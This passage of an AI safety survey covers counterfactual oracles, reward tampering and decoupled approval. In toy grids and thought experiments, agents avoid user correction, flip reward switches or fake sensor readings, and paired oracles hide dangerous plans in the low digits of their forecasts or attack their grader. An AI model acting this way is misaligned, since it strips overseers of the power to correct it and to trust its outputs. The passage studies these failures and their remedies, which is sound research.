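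The selector was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Because it copies parameters as well as settings, it can select directly for learners that influence their environment. It ranks learners by their performance on the last step of the interval, which their earlier influence may already have improved.

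Ordinary gradient methods almost never exploited their influence on their own, but learners often did when population-based training selected among them, especially in large populations with short intervals. When Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer optimizer that maximized total reward over each interval, learners again exploited their influence, but only if the interval was longer than one step.

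Population-based training produced cooperation even with one-step intervals, so looking further ahead cannot explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the training exploits a correlation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is now receiving the benefit of that. They found a similar effect without a selector in Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The learner mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. This is weaker evidence, because it required an artificial starting state and an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, the learner always defected.

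These failures are consistent with the earlier point that correlation alone creates no control incentive, because here a learner's past actions cause the state from which it later benefits.

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of improving a copy goes to whichever learner arrives next. With context swapping, the results of both tests were close to those without a selector, though learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time in populations of 10 with one-step intervals. It also stopped Q-learning from cooperating most of the time.

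Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of news recommendation, with 10 types of users and 10 types of articles. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. It increased these changes only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Below that, recommenders trained with it changed their users less than those trained without it. Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes. Krueger and colleagues consider it unsuited to this setting because the copies of the environment diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in another.

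The researchers built the opportunity for influence into each environment, so we can't use the results to estimate how often such opportunities arise in real systems. But the results show that adding a selector can change what a learner does without changing its loss. *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* discusses the further difficulties of applying such a test to a trained language model.

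### Training data written by earlier models

Language models now write some of the text on which developers train later models. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses this loop under the assumption that each model fits its training data perfectly. Let $P^*$ be the distribution of the next token in fresh, high-quality text, and let $P_t$ be the prediction of the model in round $t$. If a share $\lambda$ of the next corpus comes from the current model and the rest is fresh, then

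$$P_{t+1} - P^* = \lambda\,(P_t - P^*).$$

Each round multiplies any distortion by $\lambda$, so the distortion shrinks. In the earlier two-token example, half of human texts begin with A, after which the second token is certain. Suppose a distorted model writes A with probability 0.756, and models write 90% of every later corpus ($\lambda = 0.9$). The next model gives A a probability of 0.730, and after 20 rounds the probability is 0.531. The loop does not increase the probability of A, even though A makes the following token easier to predict.

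With no fresh text, the distortion stays the same size. Hardt also proves that convergence still occurs if the share of fresh text falls towards zero, as long as the shares add up to infinity over time. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on are not.

Keeping all the old text slows the correction. If developers add to one growing pool, and 10% of each addition is fresh, the distortion after $t$ rounds falls roughly as $t^{-0.1}$, so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. If each new corpus replaces the last, halving the distortion takes about seven rounds.

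Real corpora are finite, which causes a different problem. Hardt cites studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text produce less varied output, which is known as model collapse. The two-token example shows why this happens if each new corpus consists of $n$ texts from the current model and no fresh text. The share of texts that begin with A moves up or down a little by chance in each round. If each new model copies the observed share $a$ exactly, the average value of $a(1-a)$ is multiplied by $1 - 1/n$ per round. Eventually all texts begin with the same token, which is equally likely to be A or B if the model starts at 0.5.

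The text has become more predictable, but not because training favoured predictable text. If it had, the models would end with A more often than with B. So a loss of variety in model-written text is poor evidence of an incentive to control the data. A better test would compare openings that are equally common in human text and check whether those with more predictable continuations become more common.

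Selection across rounds can create that preference here too. Suppose a developer maintains several lines of models, each trained partly on the output of its predecessors, and keeps the line with the lowest loss on its own latest corpus. If the models in one line always write A and supply 90% of the next corpus, 95% of that corpus begins with A. The best achievable loss on it is 0.39 bits, compared with 2 bits for a line that reproduces human text. The developer would therefore keep the line that had made its own data easy to predict. If the developer instead compared all the lines on the same human text, written before any of the models existed, the models' output could not change the text they were scored on, and the distorted line would do worse.

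### Measuring the influence of a prediction

Whether a particular system has an arrow from prediction to observation is an empirical question. Hardt analyses linear feedback, in which one part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model and the rest is proportional to its prediction. The concert example has this form, with a fixed part of 0.2 and a feedback strength of 0.6. Three successive forecasts are enough to recover the strength, which is the ratio of the second change to the first. In the retraining table, the forecast falls by 0.160 and then by 0.096, which gives 0.6. The method works only if the public's response stays the same between rounds.

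Hardt also shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence on the data is much stronger than any other. Penalizing large predictions, or rescaling predictions after every round, keeps the feedback from growing without limit. If clicks depend 90% on an item's position in the ranking and 10% on its quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality. This result concerns where retraining leads, not what a selector would prefer, so it does not protect against the selection described above.

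Past data is often not enough to measure how strong the influence is. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a deterministic model gives only one prediction for each set of characteristics. If applicants with a certain income always receive the same risk score and often default, the data cannot separate the effect of the income from that of the score. Adding randomness to the predictions can solve this if the predictions are recorded. The influence can sometimes be measured without randomness, for example when predictions jump between discrete values while the characteristics vary smoothly.

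### Competition between predictors

One way to remove the incentive is to score only answers that nobody has read, so that the scored answers cannot affect the world. Competition between predictors still allows answers to affect the world but removes the benefit of using that influence.

Suppose two newspapers forecast the same concert, and the public responds to the average of their forecasts. If one gives a probability of 1 and the other gives the true probability, the true probability is 0.714. The honest newspaper's expected error is then 0.204, and the other's is 0.286. Making the event more predictable helps both newspapers, but the inaccuracy adds only to the error of the one that exaggerated.

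We can turn this into a zero-sum contest by scoring each newspaper on its own error minus its rival's. For forecasts $q_1$ and $q_2$, the expected difference is

$$0.4\left[(q_1-0.5)^2 - (q_2-0.5)^2\right].$$

The first newspaper wants to minimize this and the second wants to maximize it, so each does best by forecasting 0.5, whatever the other forecasts.

Hudson proves a result of this kind for a decision-maker who asks a forecaster what would happen under each available action. These conditional forecasts avoid the original problem if they influence the outcome only through the choice of action. But the forecaster can still mislead the decision-maker into choosing an action whose result is easy to predict.

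In an example that Hudson takes from earlier work, a good outcome has probability 0.5 under action 1 and 0.25 under action 2. The decision-maker wants the good outcome and scores the forecaster by the log of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster leads the decision-maker to choose action 1 and gets an expected score of −0.69. A forecaster that gives action 1 only a 0.2 chance of success leads the decision-maker to choose action 2, whose outcome is more predictable, and gets −0.56. Earlier research had proved that if the decision-maker always chooses the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent a single forecaster from gaining by misreporting.

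Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters. On the action taken, each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. The decision-maker compares only the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action with the best one. If one forecaster understates how good action 1 is while the other is honest, the decision-maker still chooses action 1, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.22. If both understate it, either can gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast.

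Under these rules, it is an equilibrium for every forecaster to be honest, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own forecasts. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the action that is truly best by their own preferences, and the forecasts for that action are honest. Hudson also proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this form can achieve this whatever the decision-maker's preferences. Developers would therefore have to adopt such a rule deliberately.

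The proof requires these conditions:

- All forecasters know the true probabilities.
- The forecasters reach an equilibrium, and the decision-maker keeps to the announced rule even when their forecasts conflict.
- The listed actions are specific enough that the forecasts cannot influence how someone carries them out. A diner who asks only about restaurants, for example, could still let a forecast influence the choice of dish.

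Forecasts for actions not taken can be inaccurate because nobody observes what those actions would have led to. The decision-maker can also reward honest forecasts for other acceptable actions by occasionally choosing one of those actions at random.

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks that forecast the outcomes of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. He deliberately included the effect of forecasts on the decision in the training gradient. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions taken but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. In networks that had already learned to manipulate the decision, competition between two slightly different versions of the same network reduced the manipulation faster than removing the gradient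 that rewarded it.

The theorem fits a company choosing between investments better than it fits a share-price forecast that thousands of traders read. No single decision-maker controls how the traders respond, so there is no list of actions to condition the forecast on. A developer could also undo the protection by training many competing pairs and keeping the pair with the highest combined accuracy. Both members of a pair would then benefit from a more predictable world, and the selection would favour pairs that had made it more predictable.

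## Counterfactual oracles

In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on answers that nobody has read. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) credits the design to Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, who published it in 2017.

### The procedure and its objective

Each question goes through these steps:

1. The oracle receives a question about a future outcome and produces an answer.
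2. A random device, which neither the oracle nor its users control, decides whether to show the answer or hide it. Armstrong calls hiding an "erasure".
3. If the device shows the answer, people read it and use it. The oracle gets a reward of zero, however accurate the answer turns out to be.
4. If the device hides the answer, nobody reads it. Once the outcome is known, an automatic system compares the two and sets the reward.

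Let $E$ be the event that the answer stays hidden, with probability $\varepsilon$. Let $a$ be the answer, $X$ the outcome and $S(a,X)$ the score. The expected reward is

$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[S(a,X)\mid E] + (1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0.$$

Because $\varepsilon$ does not depend on $a$, the best answer is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a\; \mathbb{E}[S(a,X)\mid E].$$

When nobody reads the answer, it doesn't affect the distribution of the outcome. Under log loss or squared error, the best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what happens if nobody reads it.

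In the earlier concert example, publishing a forecast $q$ makes the probability of a sell-out $0.2 + 0.6q$, and forecasts of 0 and 1 had the lowest expected error when the newspaper was scored on published forecasts. Suppose the probability is 0.4 if the newspaper prints no forecast. On days when the forecast stays hidden, the expected squared error of a forecast $q$ is $0.24 + (q-0.4)^2$, which is lowest at $q = 0.4$ and reaches 0.60 at $q = 1$.

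### Two causal diagrams

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each result of the random draw:

| | Arrow from answer to world | Arrow from world to reward |
|---|---|---|
| Read mode | Present | Cut, because the reward is always 0 |
| Reward mode | Cut, because nobody reads the answer | Present |

Neither diagram has a complete path from the answer through the world to the reward, so the oracle has no instrumental control incentive on the world in either mode. Everitt and colleagues instead say that in reward mode the incentive remains but the oracle cannot act on it. They are using the older concept, the value of control, which can still be positive in that mode.

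However, the oracle has to answer before the draw, so its decision must be the same in both diagrams. If we merge the diagrams into one graph and add a node for the mode, the graph includes both arrows, because each is active in one mode. The merged graph therefore contains the path from answer to world to reward, and Theorem 18 no longer rules out an incentive.

We can still rule out a control incentive from the rules of the model. We hold all the random inputs fixed, including the draw. In read mode, the reward is 0 whatever the world is like. In reward mode, the world would have been the same under any other answer. So forcing the world to the value it would have had under another answer never changes the reward, and the definition is not satisfied.

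This argument requires that whether an answer is hidden or read does not depend on the answer itself. Everitt and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An oracle that is right 80% of the time then averages 0.6 when its answers are hidden and 0 when people read them, so it would score higher if it could get more answers hidden. With the squared error or the log loss, a hidden answer usually incurs a loss and one that people read incurs none, so the oracle would do better if it could get more answers read.

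*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt and colleagues, represents the same design with a twin network, a diagram with two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual world, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual world. The answer has an arrow to the actual world, but only the counterfactual world has an arrow to the reward. Theorem 18 applies directly to this graph and rules out a control incentive on either world, for every parameterization.

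The twin network describes the objective but not how to compute the reward. When people read an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. Randomly hiding some answers solves this by creating cases where nobody reads the answer and the outcome can be observed. The diagrams with two modes represent this procedure.

Holtman proposes a version that never actually withholds answers. The oracle learns a model of the world and plans inside a modified copy of it, in which people always see a blank screen. The model therefore has to predict the effects of a blank screen, but its records contain no examples of one. Holtman treats Armstrong and O'Rorke's real erasures as a kind of exploration that supplies the missing data. As a substitute, he suggests using past occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the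 present question as a blank screen would.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly proposes that users ask for the probability of an event assuming the system's output has no effect, for instance because someone immediately deletes it. It warns that if this assumption contradicts the training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could count as valid. Sometimes erasing the output for real prevents this particular problem, because $E$ then has a positive probability and examples of it exist.

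### Teacher forcing and unread episodes

A corpus written before a model existed consists entirely of unread episodes, so training can score every token without withholding any answers. However, the corpus contains only outcomes that people have already written down. A counterfactual oracle creates unread episodes for questions about the future by hiding some of its answers, which means people can't use those answers.

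Armstrong also wrote a version for sequence predictors, after Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether the design needed a reward function at all. The predictor sees a history $h$ of past observations and its own past predictions, and has to predict the next observation $o$. When a prediction is going to be hidden, a special marker $e$ enters the history. The predictor always gives its best forecast of $o$ given $h$ followed by $e$, whether or not a real erasure is about to happen. If nothing leaks, then for any two predictions $p$ and $p'$,

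$$P(o \mid h, e, p) = P(o \mid h, e, p').$$

A fixed corpus has this property automatically, but teacher forcing alone does not provide it, as the online share-price forecaster showed.

Armstrong points out that the marker can also be used to measure influence, by comparing a forecast made with the marker to one made without it. In the concert example, the forecast would be 0.4 with the marker and 0.5 without it, if the predictor had settled on the honest published forecast. A gap identifies questions on which publication matters, though it does not prove that anybody is being manipulated.

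*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* argues that, in machine learning terms, the whole design is what its title describes. Each training question gets a label from a process that the oracle's answer cannot affect, and a simple distance measure compares the answer with the label. The oracle keeps learning for as long as it is in use. Questions are selected for training at random, and only after the oracle has answered them.

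Unusually, the scheme draws its training cases late. The essay quotes Christiano, who had described the same scheme as "counterfactual oversight". Ordinary training data become outdated and can contain accidental patterns that do not hold in use. If the learner cannot tell which cases will become training data, those cases cannot differ noticeably from the rest, so good behaviour on them should carry over to the others.

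That guarantee covers the questions and the oracle's answers but not the outcomes, which can differ between hidden and published answers because people read the published ones. The difference doesn't matter for the use Christiano had in mind, where the system predicts what a human overseer would have said if consulted. The problem is harder when outcomes depend on readers' reactions, as share prices do.

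### The cost of hiding answers

If the device hides one answer in a hundred, a hundred questions yield one training signal on average. There is a 37% chance that they yield none. A higher rate of hiding speeds up learning but withholds more of the answers that people wanted:

| Share of answers hidden | Questions needed for 1,000 signals | Answers people can read |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 99,000 |
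| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |

Each training signal is also delayed until the outcome is known. An oracle that forecasts events a year ahead learns nothing from today's hidden answer until next year. Teacher-forced training on a corpus has neither drawback.

*Problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that the zero reward for published answers could mislead the learner, since it follows good and bad answers alike. A reply suggests skipping the update for those episodes. In the simplest policy-gradient method, skipping makes no difference, because the update is the reward multiplied by a gradient and is already zero. But many implementations first subtract the average reward to reduce noise, so a published answer produces an update unrelated to its accuracy. These updates cancel on average, but at a hiding rate of 1% there are 99 of them for every informative one, so skipping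 them seems better.

The same discussion proposes training the oracle on existing data first, then using hidden answers only to keep up with changes in the world. This seems to me the only practical arrangement for a large model. It would combine a long period of teacher forcing with a few new episodes in which the answer is hidden.

The design would also fail if users tried to save money by hiding only the answers they don't need. An oracle could then infer from an important question that people would read its answer, and its answers to such questions would never affect its reward. Honest and manipulative answers to those questions would score the same, so training would provide no evidence about which the oracle gives.

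### Answers that become wrong when people read them

Even a perfect counterfactual oracle can mislead its readers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that the oracle's answer is premised on no one reading it, so reading it makes the premise false. If the outcome depends on what readers come to believe, the answer describes only what would have happened had no one read it.

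The error is small in the concert example, where the oracle forecasts 0.4 and publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 0.44. It is larger in a simulation by Armstrong, where the outcome is random and its average depends on the published prediction. One prediction in ten is erased and replaced by 0, and the oracle predicts the average outcome of those rounds. Its prediction converges to 1, which is the correct average when the published value is 0, but publishing 1 raises the average outcome to 2.

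The simulation also contained a planted "cheating" prediction of 2.5, which represented hacking the setup and brought the loss to zero. An oracle that tried 101 predictions and kept the one with the lowest recorded loss found the cheat and used it from then on. The counterfactual oracle gained nothing from the cheat, which worked only when the prediction was published, so in this case the design avoided the hack but gave up some accuracy.

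Armstrong responds to the problem of accuracy by saying that users must remember that the answer estimates what would have happened if it had been erased, not what will actually happen. A commenter on *problems with counterfactual oracles* hopes that the accidental effects of reading the answer will be small, since nothing in the process searches for large ones.

That hope is reasonable for concerts but less so for decisions that depend on the forecast. *prediction performativity and potential outcomes* discusses pneumonia triage, where a seemingly accurate prediction of low risk can become wrong by misleading doctors. As an invented example, suppose some patients have a 4% risk of death with the hospital care doctors normally order and a 15% risk at home. While its answers are hidden, the oracle correctly learns to predict 4%. Doctors who read that prediction might send the patients home.

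For warnings, the same feature is an advantage. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, recalls the Biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted the destruction of Nineveh and was surprised when the inhabitants repented and the city survived. A counterfactual oracle would have made the same prediction, because Nineveh would have been destroyed if its inhabitants had not heard the warning. Holtman notes that when we ask an oracle about future risks, we want the prophecies to negate themselves.

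The main alternative is to ask for a forecast that is still correct after people have read it, like 0.5 for the concert. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* takes this approach and notes that there are usually several such forecasts, as with the bank run, and that choosing one affects the outcome. The counterfactual question has one correct answer, but that answer describes what would happen if nobody read the forecast. I think the better question depends on whether users mainly need a warning or a number they can rely on after acting.

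When no one reads the oracle's prediction, the outcome also depends on how people react to a blank screen. They may postpone the decision or consult another oracle.

### Repeated questions and other oracles

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that people would want an answer to every question, so after an erasure they would probably ask again, perhaps in different words. If the second answer is published, it can affect the outcome used to score the first.

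Suppose that users ask the concert question twice as a matter of routine, and that the device hides each answer independently with probability 0.01. When one answer is hidden, the other is published 99% of the time. Nearly every training signal then comes from a world that has read the oracle's forecast. If training treats the recorded outcomes as fixed, the forecast $q$ settles where

$$q = 0.99\,(0.2 + 0.6q) + 0.01 \times 0.4,$$

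which gives $q \approx 0.498$. This is almost the honest published forecast of 0.5, and far from the 0.4 that the oracle was supposed to learn.

The incentive also returns. Both answers come from the same parameters, so a causal path runs from the parameters through the published answer and the concert to the hidden answer's score. At $q \approx 0.498$, the expected error of a hidden answer is about 0.25. Parameters that always forecast 0 or 1 would reduce it to about 0.20. Selecting oracles by their scores would therefore favor those parameters, even though only hidden answers are scored. Making one draw for all versions of a question would close this path, if somebody could recognize every version.

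Two separate oracles create the same problem. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden but people can read the other's. The oracles then adjust to each other until they reach a pair of self-confirming forecasts. For the concert, two oracles with independent 1% draws would again settle at 0.498.

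Armstrong's remedy is to change the condition from "if my answer is erased" to "if my answer and those of all oracles with overlapping prediction periods are erased". If two oracles each had 1% of their answers erased by independent random draws, both answers would be erased only once in 10,000 questions. A shared draw would keep the rate at one in 100, but rival companies would have to know about each other's oracles and agree to use it.

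More capable oracles might cooperate on purpose. In *hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong concedes that two such oracles are enough to make the design unsafe. Each puts into its answer the plans for a dangerous AI that would give the *other* oracle the maximum reward. If one answer is hidden and people follow the other, the oracle whose answer was hidden gets that reward. The plans could sit in the least significant digits of a forecast, where they would reduce its accuracy only slightly.

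The single-decision test misses this arrangement because each oracle's answer has a path to the other oracle's reward, but none through the world to its own oracle's reward. The oracles therefore gain only if each reasons that the other will make the same choice (superrationality), or if one process selects both for their combined score. Armstrong adds that superrational oracles would not automatically use this arrangement, since that depends on their incentives, how they make decisions and the security around them.

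A comment on the same post argues that even this reasoning is unnecessary. Suppose one oracle predicts share prices and another predicts crop yields. Each simulates a world without itself, but that world still contains the other oracle. Both could output numbers that encode the same harmful program, which would then manipulate prices and harvests to match the numbers. Each forecast would be correct for the world in which its own oracle was silent. The comment doesn't estimate how likely systems are to produce such a pair of answers, and I suspect it is very unlikely without some pressure in that direction.

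The commenter suggests that each oracle assume a blank output from every process with the same logical structure as its own, including any that simulate it. In Armstrong's similar proposal, the oracle first works out what the world would be like if everyone who models it expected some default answer, then picks its real answer as though that choice didn't affect anyone else's. He warns that another oracle could still get around this by appearing committed to a harmful answer.

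Armstrong also considers a case with a single oracle, in which an AI takes power before the forecast comes due. That AI could make the forecast come true in return for an answer that helped bring the AI about sooner. He suggests keeping prediction periods short, or agreeing on a date that no oracle's prediction period may cross, but he doesn't regard any of these solutions as clean.

### The security of the grader

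Even when no person can see the oracle's answer, the machine that scores it still receives it. In a comment on the essay about online supervised learning, Alex Turner objects that a physical system produces the loss, and the oracle's output might be able to affect that system. In the diagram, this would be an arrow from the answer to the recorded outcome or directly to the reward, present even in reward mode. A critic in *problems with counterfactual oracles* similarly complains that the design relies on a grader that can't be manipulated, but forbids anyone to look at the answers that might reveal an attack.

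Defenders reply that the grader can be very simple. It stores the answer, waits for an independently recorded outcome and computes the distance between two numbers, which leaves much less to attack than a human judge would. They add that gradient descent does not optimize for hacking the grader, because each update treats the recorded outcome as given. That is true of the update, but a developer who kept whichever oracle had the best record could still select for hacking, as in population-based training. Whether a trained oracle might attack its grader anyway, or answer differently when it expects to be read, depends on how it generalizes from training.

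The design does not score published answers, so it has no way to catch a harmful one. One worry in *problems with counterfactual oracles* is that an oracle in its early, exploratory phase might produce a dangerous message by accident. The reply is that, without optimization pressure, the chance of producing one at random is infinitesimal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes an additional check, in which a second copy of the system estimates whether showing the first copy's answer to people would cause harm. The check does not change the answer.

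## Current-reward-function optimization and decoupled approval

A counterfactual oracle gains nothing from influencing the outcome because it gets a score only for answers that nobody reads. That solution doesn't work for an agent that has to act on the world, such as a household robot, because its reward must depend on what it does to the house. Designs for such agents keep most paths from action to reward and remove one that the designers did not intend. Current-reward-function optimization removes the gain from changing the reward function, and decoupled approval removes the gain from corrupting the feedback the agent learns from.

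### A reward function that the agent can change

Textbook reinforcement learning treats the reward function as fixed. In practice it is a program on some computer, and people may update it while the agent is running, so it belongs to the world that the agent acts on. Everitt and colleagues represent this by giving the reward function its own node at every time step. If $S_t$ is the state of the world and $F_t$ is the reward function in force at time $t$, the reward is $R_t = F_t(S_t)$. An action can then raise the next reward in two ways:

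$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_1 \to F_2 \to R_2.$$

The agent can earn reward along the first path by changing the world, as its designers intended, or along the second by changing the reward function. Both paths run from a decision to a utility node, so by the path criterion the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function. A particular agent may still lack this incentive, for example if its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

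*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The agent's task is to push diamonds into a goal area, but its initial reward function has the signs reversed, giving +1 at every time step for each rock in the goal area and −1 for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares are switches that each reverse the sign of one value.

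Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes its reward by switching the diamond value to +1 and then collecting everything, which earns 3 per step. Under the intended reward function, that result is worth $1 - 2 = -1$ per step.

Stepping on the user's square also changes the reward function, and the designers want the agent to allow that. The causal diagram alone does not distinguish legitimate changes from tampering, so Everitt and colleagues define tampering by conditions that the designers assumed would hold. In this example, the conditions are that the agent does not use the switches and does not walk around the user to avoid correction.

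### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own source code, including their own reward functions. At each time step $k$, the agent does the following:

1. It takes the reward function currently in force, $F_k$.
2. For each policy it could follow, it predicts the future states $S_{k+1},\dots,S_m$.
3. It scores all of those states with $F_k$ and adds up the results.
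4. It takes the first action of the best policy, then starts again at the next step with whatever reward function is in force by then.

The objective changes from the first of these sums to the second:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_t(S_t) \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} F_k(S_t).$$

In the diagram, arrows from $F_k$ to the rewards replace those from later reward functions. The agent cannot influence $F_k$ because it was already in place when the agent chose its action. In the grid, the initial reward function counts a diamond as −1 however the switches are set later, so reversing a switch no longer directly increases the agent's reward.

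An indirect path can remain. At the next step the agent will act on $F_2$, so changing $F_2$ changes what it does later:

$$A_1 \to F_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3.$$

Here $R_3$ is the value of $S_3$ according to the first reward function. Whether this path exists depends on how the agent predicts its own behaviour in the second step of the procedure. Everitt and colleagues call an agent "TI-considering" (TI stands for time inconsistency) if it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if it would keep optimizing its current reward function even if somebody replaced it.

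The difference matters in the grid, where a wall next to the starting square puts the user on the direct route to the rocks. A TI-considering agent predicts that, after a correction, it would bring in the diamond and leave the rocks outside. Under its current reward function, that outcome is worth −1 per step, while collecting both rocks uncorrected is worth 2. Walking around the user takes a few extra moves but then earns the agent 3 more per step, so in a long enough episode it avoids the user, which means it still has an incentive to protect its reward function.

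A TI-ignoring agent expects to collect both rocks by either route. It takes the shorter one, receives the correction on the way, and then gathers diamonds. With one diamond and two rocks, the three agents compare as follows:

| Agent | Behaviour | Reward per step, as paid | Reward per step, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learner | Switches the diamond value, collects everything | 3 | −1 |
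| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the switches, collects rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Walks over the user, collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The good result in the last row depends partly on the layout. A TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to either avoid or seek correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would collect rocks for the whole episode. Everitt and colleagues also analyse an agent that treats the user's input as evidence about the intended reward function. This agent visits the user as soon as possible, but its incentive to learn more can cause problems. For example, it might interrogate the user by force.

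TI-considering agents are better when the main danger is accidental damage to a good reward function, because they protect it. TI-ignoring agents are better when people may need to change the reward function. Designers do not always choose between the two explicitly. Everitt and colleagues cite research suggesting that Q-learning may naturally produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may produce TI-considering ones.

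### What current-reward-function optimization takes for granted

The proof that a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its reward function requires two arrows to be missing from the causal diagram. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the agent's code, the agent might gain by rewriting its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the reward for a state must depend only on that state, not on which reward function is in force at the time.

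Everitt and colleagues show that a TI-considering agent's only remaining incentive is to preserve the reward function, provided that the reward function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction.

Even with all these assumptions, the agent may feed its reward function false inputs without changing the function itself. A real reward function usually receives sensor readings, not the true state of the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. In a second version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The current reward function would reward those pictures, so using it to score future outcomes does not prevent this behavior.

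One remedy is to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that predicts its observations well has reason to keep track of where the real diamonds are, even when pictures cover the lens. This remedy works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done its task.

Current-reward-function optimization and teacher forcing remove different halves of the path that a control incentive needs. Teacher forcing on a finished text removes the half from the predictions to the text. For a TI-ignoring agent, current-reward-function optimization removes the half from the later reward function to the score, though the agent's actions may well still affect that reward function. Like the redesigned recommender described earlier, the agent therefore has no control incentive even if it discovers a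 new way to exert influence, in this case by editing its code.

However, the agent's remaining incentives are much broader than a predictor's. It gains from any change to the world that scores higher under its current reward function, and the designer has to make sure those changes are desirable.

### Judging one action while taking another

Current-reward-function optimization needs a reward function that the agent can apply to imagined futures. When people judge the agent's behaviour, there may be no such function, only feedback that reaches the agent through a channel it could corrupt. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a training method for this case.

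The feedback is approval, a supervisor's numerical rating of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to learn to choose the action with the highest approval at each step. In ordinary approval training, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action. If the action inflates the score by tampering with it, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action.

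A supervisor could prevent this by scoring every proposed action before the agent carries it out, but the agent would have to wait for each score. Decoupled approval offers similar protection without the wait:

1. In state $s$, the agent samples an action $a$ to take and, independently from the same policy, a query $k$, which is an action for the supervisor to judge.
2. It takes $a$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$.
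3. The supervisor judges $k$ as an action in the old state $s$, giving the approval $\delta(s,k)$.
4. The agent receives $\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$, where $c_{s'}$ is any corruption caused by the new state.
5. Training changes the probability of $k$, the judged action, in proportion to $\tilde d$.

With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, the average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)].$$

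We can split the last term into a product because the corruption depends on $a$, and $a$ and $k$ are independent given the state and the policy. The second factor is zero because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1. This leaves the update that the agent would have received without corruption. In ordinary approval training, $k$ equals $a$, so we can't split the term and the corruption stays in the update.

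An example adapted from Uesato and colleagues has two actions. Working earns an approval of 1 and tampering earns 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. If the agent tampers half of the time, its scores are:

| Action judged | Score if the agent worked | Score if the agent tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

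Ordinary approval training uses only the 1 in the first row and the 10 in the second, so tampering appears better by 9 points. With decoupled approval, both averages contain the same 5 points of corruption, and working scores 1 point higher. If the agent tampered more or less often, both averages would change by the same amount and the difference would still be 1.

### The conditions for decoupling to work

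The derivation assumes that corruption adds the same amount to every query's score. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves.

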